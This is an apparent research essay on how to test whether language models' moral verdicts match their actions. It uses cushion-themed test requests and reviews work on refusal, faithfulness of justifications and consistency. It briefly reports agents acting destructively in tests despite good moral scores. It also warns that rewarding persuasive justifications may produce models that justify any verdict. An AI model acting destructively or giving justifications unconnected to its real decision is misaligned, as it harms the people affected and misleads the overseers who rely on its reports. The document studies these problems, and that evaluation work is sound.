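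Some evidence favours the last of these. Zhao and colleagues found separate internal signals for harmfulness and refusal. *Principled Under Pressure* summarises earlier work by Reblitz-Richardson on OLMo 3, which found that refusal relies on a narrow, harm-related part of the model's moral representations, while moral judgement uses much more of them. A model built like this would condemn the cat-fur cushion and then help to sew it, and neither output would be a mistake. But OLMo 3 is a small open model, and GPT-5 may work differently.

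Three requests about cushions would help to tell the explanations apart.

- **The model makes the choice.** It is running a craft shop and has to order either cat fur or old jumpers, at the same price and with the same demand. If it condemned the fur cushion but orders fur as readily as jumpers, its verdict has no visible effect on its actions. If it avoids the fur here but helps Ines, deference to users becomes more likely.
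- **Only the user is at risk.** Ines wants to use a dye that will irritate her own skin, and knows it. Respect for her choice predicts help, perhaps with a warning. A refusal would suggest that the model reacts to harm even when the user has accepted it.
- **Someone else is at risk.** The dye will irritate her flatmate's skin instead. Refusal here fits both explanations, because respecting Ines's choices doesn't require helping her to hurt other people.

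None of these requests is useful alone, and the researcher has to collect new verdicts on each version. A model may refuse the last request because it now judges the act involving the cushion far more wrong, not because it refuses only in response to harm. The researcher can control for this by comparing that request with one for help with a harmless act that the model condemns equally strongly. If the model refuses to help only with the harmful act, the strength of its verdict can't explain the difference.

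Asking a model more questions between its verdict and its action can show where the two diverge. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) examines models' healthcare decisions in stages: whether patients are responsible for their behaviour, whether that behaviour caused the disease, and who should receive treatment. In the cushion case, a researcher could ask whether the act is wrong, whether other people should discourage it, and whether an assistant should decline to help. A model that answers "yes", "no" and "no" is consistent, and those answers are enough to explain why it helps Ines.

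The gap between a model's moral judgement and its behaviour may grow with the stakes. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that this gap widens sharply when models work as autonomous agents. Some agents acted destructively in tests despite scoring well on moral questions. But those tests involved conflicting goals and social pressure, so they are a poor guide to how a model would respond to a user who politely asks for a sewing pattern.

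### Whether to evaluate the reasoning instead

If verdicts are hard to interpret, researchers might do better to study the models' reasoning. Snoswell and colleagues argue for this after reviewing 69 papers on the moral competence of language models. All but one measured verdicts, and 52 compared them with a reference answer, but only 33 asked for justifications.

They mainly argue that reasonable people disagree about many moral questions, so there is often no correct verdict to compare the model's with. They would instead ask whether the model's verdicts fall within an acceptable range, whether it can give adequate reasons, whether it treats similar cases alike, and whether its mistakes are understandable. Reasons matter because they let other people predict how the model will judge the next case. The argument fits taboo acts well, because the groups of adults in the 1993 interviews differed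 widely in their verdicts and no one can say which group was right.

A model can write an excellent justification that had nothing to do with its verdict. Snoswell and colleagues accept this, and want a justification to be well reasoned and to reflect how the model reached its verdict. Of the papers they reviewed, 27 assessed the quality of the reasoning, but none tested whether the verdict was based on it.

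A method from the same research group shows how easily that test can be left out. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) scores models on whether they identify the relevant features of a case, weigh them, link them to moral reasons, reach a coherent judgement, and notice missing information. This improves on counting correct verdicts, but a model could do well on all five with an argument composed to fit a verdict it would have given anyway. Scores can also differ because of ambiguous wording or a marking scheme that recognises too few moral considerations, as *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) finds.

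Faithfulness matters even more if developers use such scores in training, as Snoswell and colleagues hope they will. Rewarding convincing justifications may produce models that justify any verdict convincingly. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues trained a small model on winning arguments, and it became steadier and more emphatic but did not judge better.

The most useful part of the proposed two-part test is the requirement that a model apply its reason consistently to similar cases. McHugh and colleagues tested people in the same way by asking whether someone who cites harm as a reason to condemn Julie and Mark also objects to boxing. If a model condemns the cat-fur cushion on the grounds that fur carries disease, it should object at least as much to an unwashed jumper from someone with an infectious skin condition, and it should drop its objection if a laboratory sterilises the fur. A researcher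 can check both from the model's verdicts, without trusting its explanation.
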